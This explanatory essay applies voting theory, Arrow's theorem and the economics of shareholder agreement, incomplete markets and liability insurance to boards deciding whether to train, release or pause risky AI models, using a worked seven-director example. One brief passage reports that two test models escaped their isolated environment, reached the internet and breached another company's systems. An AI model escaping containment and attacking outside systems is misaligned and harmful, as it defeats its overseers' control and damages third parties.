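# Voting rules and company governance for decisions about risky AI projects

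## What is being decided, by whom, and what a decision rule consists of

A decision rule is a procedure that turns the votes or judgments of several people into one decision. Juries, parliaments and shareholder meetings all use one. Social choice theory, the study of such procedures, began with Nicolas de Condorcet in the 1780s, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. Its results hold for any group that must choose a single course of action, including the people who own, run or live alongside a company that builds very capable AI systems.

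An AI company has to decide whether to start a large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Once the model is trained, the company must decide whether to use it internally, for instance in research on the next model, and whether to release it to customers. The company can also delay any of these steps, or stop for good.

Two leading American developers made decisions of this kind in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.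 The excerpt from the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives two main reasons, which are to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model internally for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

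In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely.

### Who has a stake, and why the decision is joint

Far more people have a stake in these choices than take part in them. Founders and directors have staked their reputations, and often their fortunes, on the company. Investors usually gain from an early release. At Anthropic they now include anyone who buys the stock, since the company raised $81 billion on the public market on 19 November (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Staff depend on the company for their pay but are also likely to see a fault first, as OpenAI's researchers did. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to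 pace development (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Customers want a better tool but may be harmed if it misbehaves. Rival firms benefit whenever a competitor waits. Governments have citizens to protect, and Amodei wants them to have the power to block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

Decisions about risky AI projects also affect people with no tie to the company. CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that over the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. So even testing a model can harm outsiders. The possible benefits are just as widespread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be capable of curing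 most major diseases within five to ten years, and lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. On that view, delay also harms people, because they wait longer for cures. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, and observe that a small number of decision-makers now make most of the important choices.

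The decision is joint because the company makes one choice and everyone lives with it. Seven people who disagree about when to release a model still get only one release date. Somebody who distrusts the model can decline to buy it, but still has to live in a world where other people use it.

A company can slightly narrow the range of effects that people must share by using structured access or staged release, both of which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own machines, screens customers and cuts off those who misuse it. Under staged release, the developer releases a smaller model first. Neither method lets an individual opt out, and where markets are incomplete, people cannot insure against some of the possible futures either.

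### A board of seven

Suppose an AI company has finished training a model. In the company's own tests, the model does better work than its predecessor but occasionally goes beyond its instructions. A rival will probably release something similar within months. The company's seven directors must choose among three options: "release now", "release after outside tests" and "hold". The table lists the parts of their initial decision rule, each of which the company could have chosen differently.

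| Part of the rule | What it fixes | On this board |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the vote is about, and when it takes place | What to do with the finished model |
| Options | The courses open to the voters | Release now; release after outside tests; hold |
| Voters | Whose ballots count | The seven directors |
| Weights | How much each ballot counts | One vote each |
| Threshold | The share of votes a proposal must exceed to replace the default | One half, so four votes |
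| Default | What happens if no proposal passes | Hold |
| Enforcement | What makes people carry out the result | The company's charter |

Mathematical work on voting mostly concerns the middle of this table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible combination of votes, given a fixed set of voters and a fixed problem. Somebody has to choose the question, the options and the voters before the rule can be applied, and somebody has to carry out the result.

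A board could turn its votes into a decision in a huge number of ways. In a yes-or-no vote, seven directors can produce 2⁷ = 128 combinations of ballots. A rule assigns yes, no or a tie to each combination, so there are 3¹²⁸ possible rules, a number with 62 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd, but a board still needs reasons to choose one of the others.

Under weighted majority rule, a director's yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, each multiplied by that director's weight, and the proposal passes if the sum is above zero. With equal weights, this is ordinary majority voting. Changing only the weights can reverse a result. On a board of seven, if the chair has a weight of three and everyone else has a weight of one, the chair and two colleagues (five votes) defeat the other four directors (four votes).

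The default is easy to overlook because nobody votes for it. OpenAI said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anthropic's delay runs for at least six weeks, and KTVU reports that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Read literally, these are opposite defaults. OpenAI would need a decision to restart training and Anthropic would need one to keep delaying it, so a divided board would leave training paused at OpenAI but let it start in the new year at Anthropic. Neither company was drafting a voting rule, however, so the exact wording may not mean much.

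"Release after outside tests" contains a second decision, because someone must later judge whether the model passed. Bachmann and colleagues recommend that the group agree on measures and pass marks at the start of development, and they warn that even then it may be unclear whether a system has met them. Two directors can both vote for this option when one expects the tests to be a formality and the other sees a real chance that release will be refused.

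A vote is only advice unless it can be enforced. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Axon, a company that makes tasers. It announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Outsiders also need some way to check whether a company has done what it decided. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and reached a natural gap before the next, and readers could not tell from the announcement alone.

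### The vocabulary of voting

A *preference ordering* is a voter's ranking of the options from best to worst. Theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. A complete ordering ranks every pair of options. In a transitive ordering, a voter who prefers "hold" to "release after outside tests", and "release after outside tests" to "release now", also prefers "hold" to "release now". Three options allow six such orderings without ties. An ordering does not record how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, so a director who finds "release now" slightly worse than "hold" and a director who finds it catastrophic may hand in identical ballots.

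With a *simple majority*, a proposal passes when more than half of the votes favour it. A *supermajority* is any threshold above one half, and *unanimity* requires every vote. A *veto* is the power of one person or body to block a proposal alone. On the board of seven, with equal weights and no abstentions, the thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Votes to pass | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|
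| Simple majority | 4 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 5 | 3 |
| Three quarters | 6 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 7 | 1 |

As the last row shows, unanimity gives every director a veto. Blocking a proposal only brings about the default, so the value of a veto depends on what the default is. If the default is "hold", a single director who opposes release can prevent it, but a single director who supports release can't get the model released by blocking the alternatives.

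A veto can also be held by someone outside the group that makes the first decision. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in December 2023, executives decided whether to release a model and the board could reverse their decision, even if the executives had judged the model safe, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. The executives' decision was the default and stood unless the board reversed it.

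Thresholds are simplest with two options. With three, the seven directors' first choices might split three, two and two, so that no option has four votes. Condorcet suggested comparing the options two at a time. An option that beats every other in a two-way vote is now called a *Condorcet winner*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. A has the most first places, eight, but the other thirteen voters all put A last. C has fewer first places than A or B but wins every head-to-head comparison, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, which makes C the Condorcet winner. Not everyone thinks C should therefore win. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda also considered the margins,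 and B comes first on his count, having lost to C by a single vote and beaten D by 21 to 0. When majorities run in a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner.

### Disagreement in values and disagreement in beliefs

Directors who vote differently may want different things, or they may want the same thing but expect different consequences. A choice between only two options, releasing now and holding, shows why this distinction matters. Let G be the gain if the release goes well, L the loss if it causes serious harm, and p the probability of that harm. If holding counts as zero, releasing is better on average when (1 − p) × G > p × L, or equivalently, when p < G / (G + L).

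Ruth thinks the loss would be 19 times the gain, so she accepts any risk below 1 in 20, or 5%. She puts the risk at 2% and votes to release. Omar weighs gain and loss as Ruth does but puts the risk at 10%, so he votes to hold. Ines agrees with Ruth that the risk is 2%, but she thinks the loss would be 99 times the gain, so her limit is 1% and she also votes to hold.

Omar and Ines cast the same vote for unrelated reasons. If outside tests persuaded everyone that the risk is 2%, Omar would change sides and Ines would not. Ruth and Omar differed in their beliefs, so the remedy is evidence, such as more tests, shared data, or a way of pooling their estimates before they vote. Ruth and Ines differ in their values, broadly defined to include what they care about and how much of the gain or loss would fall on them or the people they speak for. Agreeing on the risk would not resolve their disagreement,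 but they can vote, bargain, compensate whoever stands to lose, or change the plan to make the worst case less bad.

The standard for judging a voting rule also depends on whether people disagree about facts or about what they want. Whether a technology is safe is a question with a right answer, so a rule can be judged by how often it would produce that answer. When people simply want different things, there is no right answer, and the rule has to be judged by how it treats the voters, for example whether it counts them equally.

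Much of the public argument about AI looks like a disagreement in beliefs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while President Trump called worries about danger to humanity a hoax. Both almost certainly agree that human extinction would be bad. A calmer exchange between Amodei and Lifland follows the same pattern. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants very small risks but believes that getting there would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

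Disagreements often mix beliefs and values. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies three reasons Amodei opposes a pause: authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The first reason mixes belief and values, the second is largely a matter of values, and the third is a belief. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. This is a good question because it assumes everyone would take part, so any remaining disagreement must be about something else.

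Beliefs about rivals need to be considered separately, because no test of the model will settle them. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, argues with illustrative figures that if things have an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when another developer does, stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic. That follows if another developer is sure to press on. Suppose instead that another developer presses on with probability q, and that things certainly go right if nobody does (a generous assumption, which also ignores the benefits forgone). Stopping then gives a 1 − 0.4q chance of things going right, which is better than 80% whenever q is below one half. Two directors could agree about the model, the stakes and both of RogerDearnaley's figures, and still vote differently because only one of them expects rivals to hold back.

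A ballot marked "hold" doesn't record any of this. The board can learn more by having each director write down, before the vote, their estimate of the probability of serious harm and the highest probability at which they would still release. Omar would write 10% and 5%, and Ines would write 2% and 1%. The answers may be unreliable, because a director set on a particular result has a reason to distort both numbers.

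## Checking whether market prices can settle the question

Companies make most decisions without a vote among everyone concerned. Managers choose the option they expect to add most to the value of the company's shares, and an owner who disagrees can sell. If this worked for a risky AI release, the board of seven could calculate the effect on share value instead of voting. Economists have shown that it works only under strict conditions.

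### Why owners agree when markets are complete

Suppose the future can turn out in three ways, which economists call states. In a boom, AI makes nearly everyone richer. In the displacement state, AI does much of today's paid work and many wages collapse. In a catastrophe, an AI-caused disaster ruins businesses across the economy, though people survive. Markets are complete if people can buy and sell income in each state separately, either through contracts that pay $1 in one state and nothing in the others, or through combinations of assets with the same payoffs. Otherwise, they are incomplete.

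Paul is a translator who owns some of the company's shares. He would lose his wages in displacement, so he would pay 40 cents today for an extra $1 in that state. Nadia, another shareholder, lives off her investments and would pay only 20 cents. These amounts are their shadow prices for income in displacement, which reflect both how likely each person thinks that state is and how badly they would need money in it.

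Nadia and Paul have a reason to trade because their shadow prices differ. If Nadia sells Paul a promise of $1 in the displacement state for 30 cents, each is 10 cents better off by their own valuation. Paul then needs money in that state slightly less and Nadia slightly more, so his shadow price falls and hers rises. They keep trading until the two prices are equal. With complete markets, this happens in every state.

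Owners with the same shadow prices also agree about what the company should do. Each values a change of plan by multiplying the change in payout per share in each state by that state's shadow price and adding up the results, so they all get the same total. A plan that is worth $5 a share more to Nadia is worth $5 a share more to Paul, even if he thinks displacement is likely and she doesn't, because they have already traded on that difference. Both therefore want the company to maximise its market value.

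The second condition is that the company must be too small to move market prices. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of work on the subject, reports that many economists in the 1970s overlooked this condition. If a release makes income in a boom much more plentiful, that income becomes cheaper, which helps owners who planned to buy it and hurts owners who planned to sell. If the company decides before they trade, these owners can disagree about the release even in complete markets.

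Hart's *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979) showed that when every firm is negligible relative to the economy, shareholders want to maximise market value even if markets are incomplete. They may still disagree about which plan would maximise it, because some of the prices they need are missing. Leading AI developers are also hardly negligible. Before Anthropic went public, it was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

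### Two owners and one share

Now suppose the separate contracts don't exist and Nadia and Paul can trade only the company's shares. The company plans to release its model after outside tests, and someone proposes releasing it now instead.

| | Boom | Displacement | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout per share, release after outside tests | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Payout per share, release now | $140 | $10 | $0 |
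| Nadia's shadow price for $1 | 50 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Paul's shadow price for $1 | 40 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |

Under the existing plan, a share is worth $50 + $12 + $4 = $66 to Nadia and $40 + $24 + $2 = $66 to Paul. The totals match because either of them would have bought more if the share had been worth more to them than its price. But trading a single share equalises only the total, and their shadow prices for the individual states remain different.

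Releasing now would make the share worth $70 + $2 = $72 to Nadia and $56 + $4 = $60 to Paul. She gains $6 a share and he loses $6, although both bought at the same price. If half the shares belong to people like Nadia and half to people like Paul, the average valuation is still $66, so a manager who goes by that average has no reason to prefer either plan.

Raising the boom payout of "release now" to $150 lifts the average valuation to $70.50, but Paul values the share at only $64 and still prefers to wait. With complete markets, trade might have brought both owners to shadow prices of 45, 30 and 15 cents. Each would then have valued the improved plan at $70.50 and voted for it. Giving them access to a savings account would change nothing, because both already value a certain $1 at 90 cents.

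These figures assume that the shares are a small part of each owner's wealth, so the new payouts barely change the owners' shadow prices, and that the vote takes place after trading has closed. If Paul could still sell at $66, he would avoid most of the loss, but he would give up an asset that had paid him $60 a share in the state where he loses his wages. His sale would also pass votes to people who like the new plan. Crès and Tvede, in *Production in Incomplete Markets*, find that this effect can destabilise company decisions even under very high supermajorities.

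Crès and Tvede conclude that profit maximisation isn't a well-defined aim for a company when markets are incomplete. They add that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting grew out of his attempt to resolve this kind of disagreement among shareholders.

### How much disagreement trade leaves

The remaining disagreement has a simple geometry. Let a, b and c be an owner's shadow prices for boom, displacement and catastrophe, and treat them as a point in three-dimensional space. Anyone who trades the share at $66 must have shadow prices that satisfy

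100a + 60b + 20c = 66.

This equation describes a plane. Nadia and Paul both lie on it, so owners like them can differ in two independent directions instead of three.

Each additional asset that Nadia and Paul can both trade adds an equation that their shadow prices must satisfy, and so removes one way those prices can differ, unless the asset's payouts are a combination of the others'. Suppose an insurer starts selling a contract that pays only in displacement. Nadia and Paul will trade until they have the same b. Their shadow prices for the other two states can still differ, but only in a fixed ratio. If hers for the boom is one cent above his, hers for catastrophe must be five cents below his.

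Tvede and Crès give the general result in *Voting in Assemblies of Shareholders and Incomplete Markets*. With S possible states of the world and J firms, trade leaves shareholders disagreeing in at most S − J dimensions. When J equals S, markets are complete and shareholders have nothing left to disagree about. S − J also determines how large a supermajority the voting rule must require to guarantee that some plan can't be outvoted by any alternative.

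The count makes real stock markets look better at bringing owners into agreement than they are, because Tvede and Crès assume that no firm's payouts duplicate those of other firms. If the shares of several AI developers rise and fall together, they bring owners little closer to agreement than one share would. There are also many possible states, since job displacement could be fast or slow and could affect translators years before electricians.

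Market prices can settle some decisions even without the missing markets. Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, showed that all shareholders judge a decision alike if it leaves the set of returns available in the economy unchanged. Suppose the company could expand its existing business by a tenth, adding $10, $6 and $2 to the three payouts. Nadia and Paul would both value this at $6.60 a share, and both would approve if it cost $5. A board can therefore use market value to decide how far to expand its existing business. "Release now" is harder because it changes the proportions between the payouts, and no multiple of the old share pays $140, $10 and nothing.

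In Ekern and Wilson's analysis, owners also agree if they care only about the average and variance of their portfolio returns. Zierhut and Hara prove a version of this in which people can save and borrow safely and can reproduce all their other income, including wages, with traded assets. Paul doesn't meet that last requirement, because no traded asset reproduces a translator's salary.

### Harm to people who own no shares

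Even unanimous owners can make a bad decision if the harm falls on other people. Suppose a release earns the owners $2 billion and costs everyone else $3 billion. Every shareholder would vote for it, but the world would be $1 billion worse off. Zierhut and Hara note that shareholder unanimity is not a standard of welfare. A manager who serves shareholders looks for a plan that suits them, while a planner who serves society must also consider outsiders and can make transfers to them.

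This is an externality, a separate failure from the one that divides Nadia and Paul. New financial contracts could end their dispute without giving the company any reason to protect outsiders. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems, unanimity among OpenAI's shareholders would have made no difference to Hugging Face. Potential victims can buy insurance, but then they pay the premium while the company chooses the risk. Investors who own shares in both companies would bear some of the harm, which may change how they vote.

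In the extreme case, a contract that promises $1 million if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because no insurer would survive to pay it and nobody would be left to collect. Shareholders would therefore all agree that the shadow price of income after extinction is zero, but they can't infer from this how bad extinction would be.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release that would raise the probability of extinction by one percentage point. As investors, its shareholders would lose about 1% of their expected future dividends, worth $10 billion. If the release would add $20 billion to the company's value as long as people survive, its market value would still rise. This calculation leaves out the value of people's lives, including the shareholders' own. A shareholder who wants to stay alive may well vote against a plan that would raise the share price, and the vote would record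 an objection that the price doesn't reflect.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing is about various risks.

### When people would rather block AI than bear the risk

Missing markets may also affect whether the public allows AI development at all, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this effect. AI agents generated the paper, including its proofs, from a specification and a set of tests. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of one appendix and corrected a handful of errors by hand.

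In the model, a typical household can buy publicly traded shares but not founders' stakes or other private AI equity. Each year there is a 1% chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half. A singularity has a 70% chance of being good, in which case the household's share of total consumption also grows and its own consumption more than doubles. In the bad case, its share halves, so its consumption falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75) even though total consumption has risen.

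The household can veto AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. Development is efficient in the sense that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the household vetoes it because it cannot insure against the bad version. If the household could buy the private equity, its consumption would rise by half in both versions and it would allow development.

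Chen says in the preface that the veto proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. But the numerical example includes a 5% chance that a singularity causes extinction. With that chance set to zero and the paper's other figures unchanged, the veto is still worthwhile for the household, though only narrowly. The household would give up about 1.2% of its consumption forever to avoid the gamble, and the veto costs 1%.

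The household also has to be very cautious to oppose development. The example uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 10, where a higher number means a stronger dislike of losses. At 4, the value the paper uses to calculate share prices, the same household would welcome development. So the model shows that missing markets could lead people to block a technology that would benefit them on average, but it is weak evidence that they are doing so now.

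Anthropic's flotation in November made some formerly private AI equity available to anyone. But some of the future gains may go to companies that don't exist yet, and nobody can buy a stake in those. Chen's alternative is to tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to households. In one extreme case, output grows tenfold while a household's consumption would halve without the transfer. A 30% tax leaves the household consuming three and a half times what it did before, even after considerable waste.

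### Whether insurance or liability could restore a price

The best argument against holding a vote is that the law could put a price on the harm to outsiders that markets leave out. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the company had to pay for all of it, the release would lose $3 billion on average, and shareholders who care only about profit would turn it down.

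This works only if the company can pay. If it has only $100 billion to lose, its expected bill is just $1 billion and the release looks profitable again. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with its own money at stake would charge more for a riskier release. The company would also have to pay the premium before any accident, when it can still change its plans.

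In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines how far this could go for the leading AI developers. Insurers probably already cover most of the small accidents that AI causes, but existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that the most any one company can insure commercially is about $20 billion, which is one twenty-fifth of the harm in the example above.

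Trout thinks overconfidence and the race for market share do more than the prospect of bankruptcy to make developers careless, at least among giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which have net assets in the hundreds of billions. An insurer could counter both by charging for risk and insisting on precautions. But insurance can also make a company less careful, since somebody else pays for its accidents, and insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes. This would encourage a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

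*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about the market as a whole. It argues that insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if they pool incident data and agree on standards. Past claims are a poor guide to models that improve so quickly, so the paper suggests basing prices partly on how a system performs in tests. Many of its authors work in insurance and would gain from a bigger market, but they acknowledge the obstacles. For example, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause many claims at once.

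For the worst survivable disasters, Trout and colleagues look beyond ordinary insurance to a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. Even these might leave much of the harm unpriced. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. If a court awarded damages only for the direct losses, the developer would pay for a small fraction of the harm it caused.

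This suggests that insurance and liability can replace a vote where losses are modest and frequent, and might do so for some larger accidents if governments required adequate cover. They can't replace a vote on extinction risk, which Trout calls obviously uninsurable on commercial terms. Trout suggests that a government could still charge developers a premium for that risk and spend the money on safety. The premium would effectively be a tax on dangerous activity, and it could work without anyone making a claim. But the government would first have to settle on a probability of extinction and a value for everything that would be lost, and it couldn't get either number from a market.

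## Framing the question so that majorities do not go in circles

The seven directors have to vote on what to do with the board's model because market prices can't settle the question. Suppose six of them fall into three pairs, and the seventh, the chair, votes only to break a tie.

| Pair | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Release now | Release after outside tests | Hold |
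| Testers | Release after outside tests | Hold | Release now |
| Sceptics | Hold | Release now | Release after outside tests |

The sellers fear losing customers to a rival, so they count every month of delay as a loss. The testers won't release a model that no outsider has examined. The sceptics think the outside tests are too weak to catch the fault that worries them. They would prefer not to release the model at all, but if it must be released, they want it released now with a frank warning rather than in three months with a certificate that makes customers careless.

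"Release now" beats "release after outside tests" by four votes to two, because the sellers and the sceptics both prefer it. "Release after outside tests" beats "hold" by four to two, with the votes of the sellers and the testers. "Hold" beats "release now" by four to two, with the votes of the testers and the sceptics. The result is a majority cycle, meaning that whichever option the board adopts, four directors would prefer another one. The chair's vote can't end the cycle, because four votes are already a majority of seven.

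No director is being inconsistent. The circle arises because each of the three majorities consists of different people.

### Whoever sets the order picks the winner

A chair who puts the options to a vote two at a time can get any result, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between releasing now and testing, releasing now wins and then loses to holding. If it is between testing and holding, testing wins and then loses to releasing now. If it is between releasing now and holding, holding wins and then loses to testing.

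Many boards and legislatures vote on amendments to a motion before they vote on the motion itself. The final vote is between the motion, amended or not, and doing nothing. Suppose a seller moves to release the model and a tester proposes an amendment to require outside tests. The amendment fails by four to two, the motion fails by four to two, and the model stays on hold. Four directors prefer a tested release to holding, but they never get to vote on that choice.

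*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) describes how the US Congress may have done the same thing in the 1950s. Democrats proposed federal aid for schools, and Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny it to states with segregated schools. Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best and no bill least. Southern Democrats wanted the original bill but preferred no bill to the amended one. Republicans wanted no bill but preferred the amended bill to the original. The amendment passed, the amended bill failed, and schools got no aid, although a majority would have chosen the original bill over no bill.

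The northern Democrats could have got that bill passed by voting against an amendment they favoured. The sellers have the same option, and the sceptics can't stop them. If the sellers vote for outside tests in the first round, testing then beats "hold", and they get their second choice instead of their third. But some people suspect that the Republicans in Congress voted strategically, backing Powell's amendment only to defeat the bill. If so, there may have been no cycle.

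It is hard to tell from a board's votes whether its majorities go in circles, because two votes on three options leave one pair untested. Directors would notice a defeated option that keeps coming back, or a majority that wants to reopen a decision as soon as the board has made it. They might also argue about the order of business as fiercely as about the AI model. To find out for certain, a board can have every director rank all the options on paper, then count how many prefer each option in every pair, which takes a few minutes with seven ballots.

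### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer way of counting would remove the problem. Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no way of counting rankings escapes every trouble of this kind. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a single consistent group ranking, under three conditions:

- If every voter ranks A above B, the group ranking puts A above B.
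- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, whatever they think of C.
- No voter is a dictator, whose ranking of any two options always becomes the group's.

No rule can do all this. Voting on pairs meets the three conditions, but the group ranking can go in a circle. Borda's method, which gives points for each place in a ranking, always produces a consistent order but violates the second condition. Suppose the chair votes too and agrees with the sellers. With two points for a first place and one for a second, "release now" gets eight points, testing seven and "hold" six. Without testing on the ballot, "hold" beats "release now" by four votes to three, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

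When there are three or more options, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance, except dictatorship, sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies to voting rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Directors' rankings usually follow some pattern, and certain patterns keep majorities from going in circles.

### Voting on one quantity

Suppose the board has agreed to release the model eventually and is voting only on how many months to wait. The directors' ideal delays are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Each director likes a delay less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked because a graph of each director's preferences has only one peak.

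The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that in this case the median voter's ideal beats every alternative. Here the median is three months. The directors who want 3, 6, 9 and 12 months would vote for it over any shorter delay, and those who want 0, 1, 2 and 3 would vote for it over any longer one. Three months is therefore a stable outcome, meaning that no alternative can defeat it under the voting threshold in force. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) explains that single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles among the other options. The most cautious director gains nothing by asking for 36 months instead of 12, because the median would still be three months.

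Black's result also explains why the three pairs produced a cycle. On a line from "release now" to "hold", testing lies in the middle, but the sceptics rank it last. If they trusted the tests enough to rank testing second, it would beat each of the other options by four to two. So a board can sometimes prevent a cycle by improving the compromise before it votes, in this case by commissioning tests that the sceptics would trust.

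### Voting on pace and safety spending together

Most plans for a risky model vary in more than one way. Suppose the board asks Ruth, Omar and Ines to decide how long to wait and how much to spend on safety in the meantime. Ruth wants to wait 4 months and spend $40 million. Omar wants to wait 10 months and spend $40 million, because he expects extra time to reveal more faults than extra money would. Ines wants to wait 4 months and spend $100 million, mostly on better containment.

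Their ideal points are (4, 4), (10, 4) and (4, 10), with months on the first axis and tens of millions of dollars on the second. These points form a right-angled triangle. Each person prefers whichever plan is closer to their own point. They start from a compromise inside the triangle, 6 months and $60 million, and vote on a series of changes. The table gives each person's distance from each plan.

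| Plan | Ruth | Omar | Ines | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (6, 6) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| First change: (6, 3) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | Ruth and Omar |
| Second change: (3, 3) | 1.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Ruth and Ines |
| Third change: (10, 10) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Omar and Ines |

After three majority votes, they have a plan for 10 months and $100 million that all three like less than the one they started with. They could vote unanimously to go back, but then somebody could propose the first change again.

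Each change in the chain moves the plan almost to its reflection in the straight line through two people's ideal points. The reflection is exactly as far from each of those points as the current plan is, so a point just short of the reflection is closer to both. The reflection of (6, 6) in the line between Ruth and Omar is (6, 2), and the first change stops just short of it, at (6, 3). Further reflections in other lines can move the plan as far out as anyone likes.

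Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such chains are typical when voters judge plans by their distance from an ideal plan. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Unless a stable outcome exists, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any plan to almost any other. In principle, a chair who knows everyone's preferences and controls the proposals can then get almost any plan adopted, as long as the others vote for whichever plan they prefer at each step.

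In two dimensions, a stable outcome exists only by coincidence. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, one voter's ideal must lie exactly at the stable point, and the others must pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. If Ruth's ideal were (7, 7), halfway between Omar's and Ines's, no majority could defeat it. If she then wanted to release the model one day earlier, Omar and Ines could find a change from her new ideal that suited them both. On the full board, six directors would have to form three exactly opposed pairs around the seventh. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) quotes Gerald Kramer's 1973 conclusion that such conditions can't survive "even a very modest heterogeneity of tastes".

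### Ways out, and what each one costs

The simplest remedy is to ask a single yes-or-no question. With only two options there can't be a cycle, and nobody gains by voting dishonestly. But whoever writes the question gains all the power that the chair had over the order of votes. The board of seven prefers holding to releasing now, a tested release to holding, and releasing now to a tested release, so the result depends on which two options the question offers. Each vote is four to two, and any of the results would look in the minutes like the board's settled view.

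Ruth, Omar and Ines could instead vote on one issue at a time, a procedure that Kramer and Kenneth Shepsle both studied in the 1970s. They would vote first on the delay, where their ideals are 4, 10 and 4 months, and then on spending, where their ideals are $40 million, $40 million and $100 million. The median wins each vote, so the result is 4 months and $40 million, which is exactly what Ruth wanted. Nobody can then win a vote to change only the delay or only the spending. Omar and Ines would both prefer 7 months and $70 million, and Ruth's choice survives only because the rules forbid them to propose the two changes together.

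The result also depends on how the committee divides the subject into issues, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose it voted first on the total amount of caution, measured as months plus tens of millions of dollars, and then on the balance between time and money. Ruth's ideal total is 8, and Omar's and Ines's are both 14, so 14 wins. Omar wants more time than money, Ines wants more money than time, and Ruth wants them equal, so an equal balance wins. The plan would then be 7 months and $70 million, which differs from the earlier result and is equally far from all three ideals.

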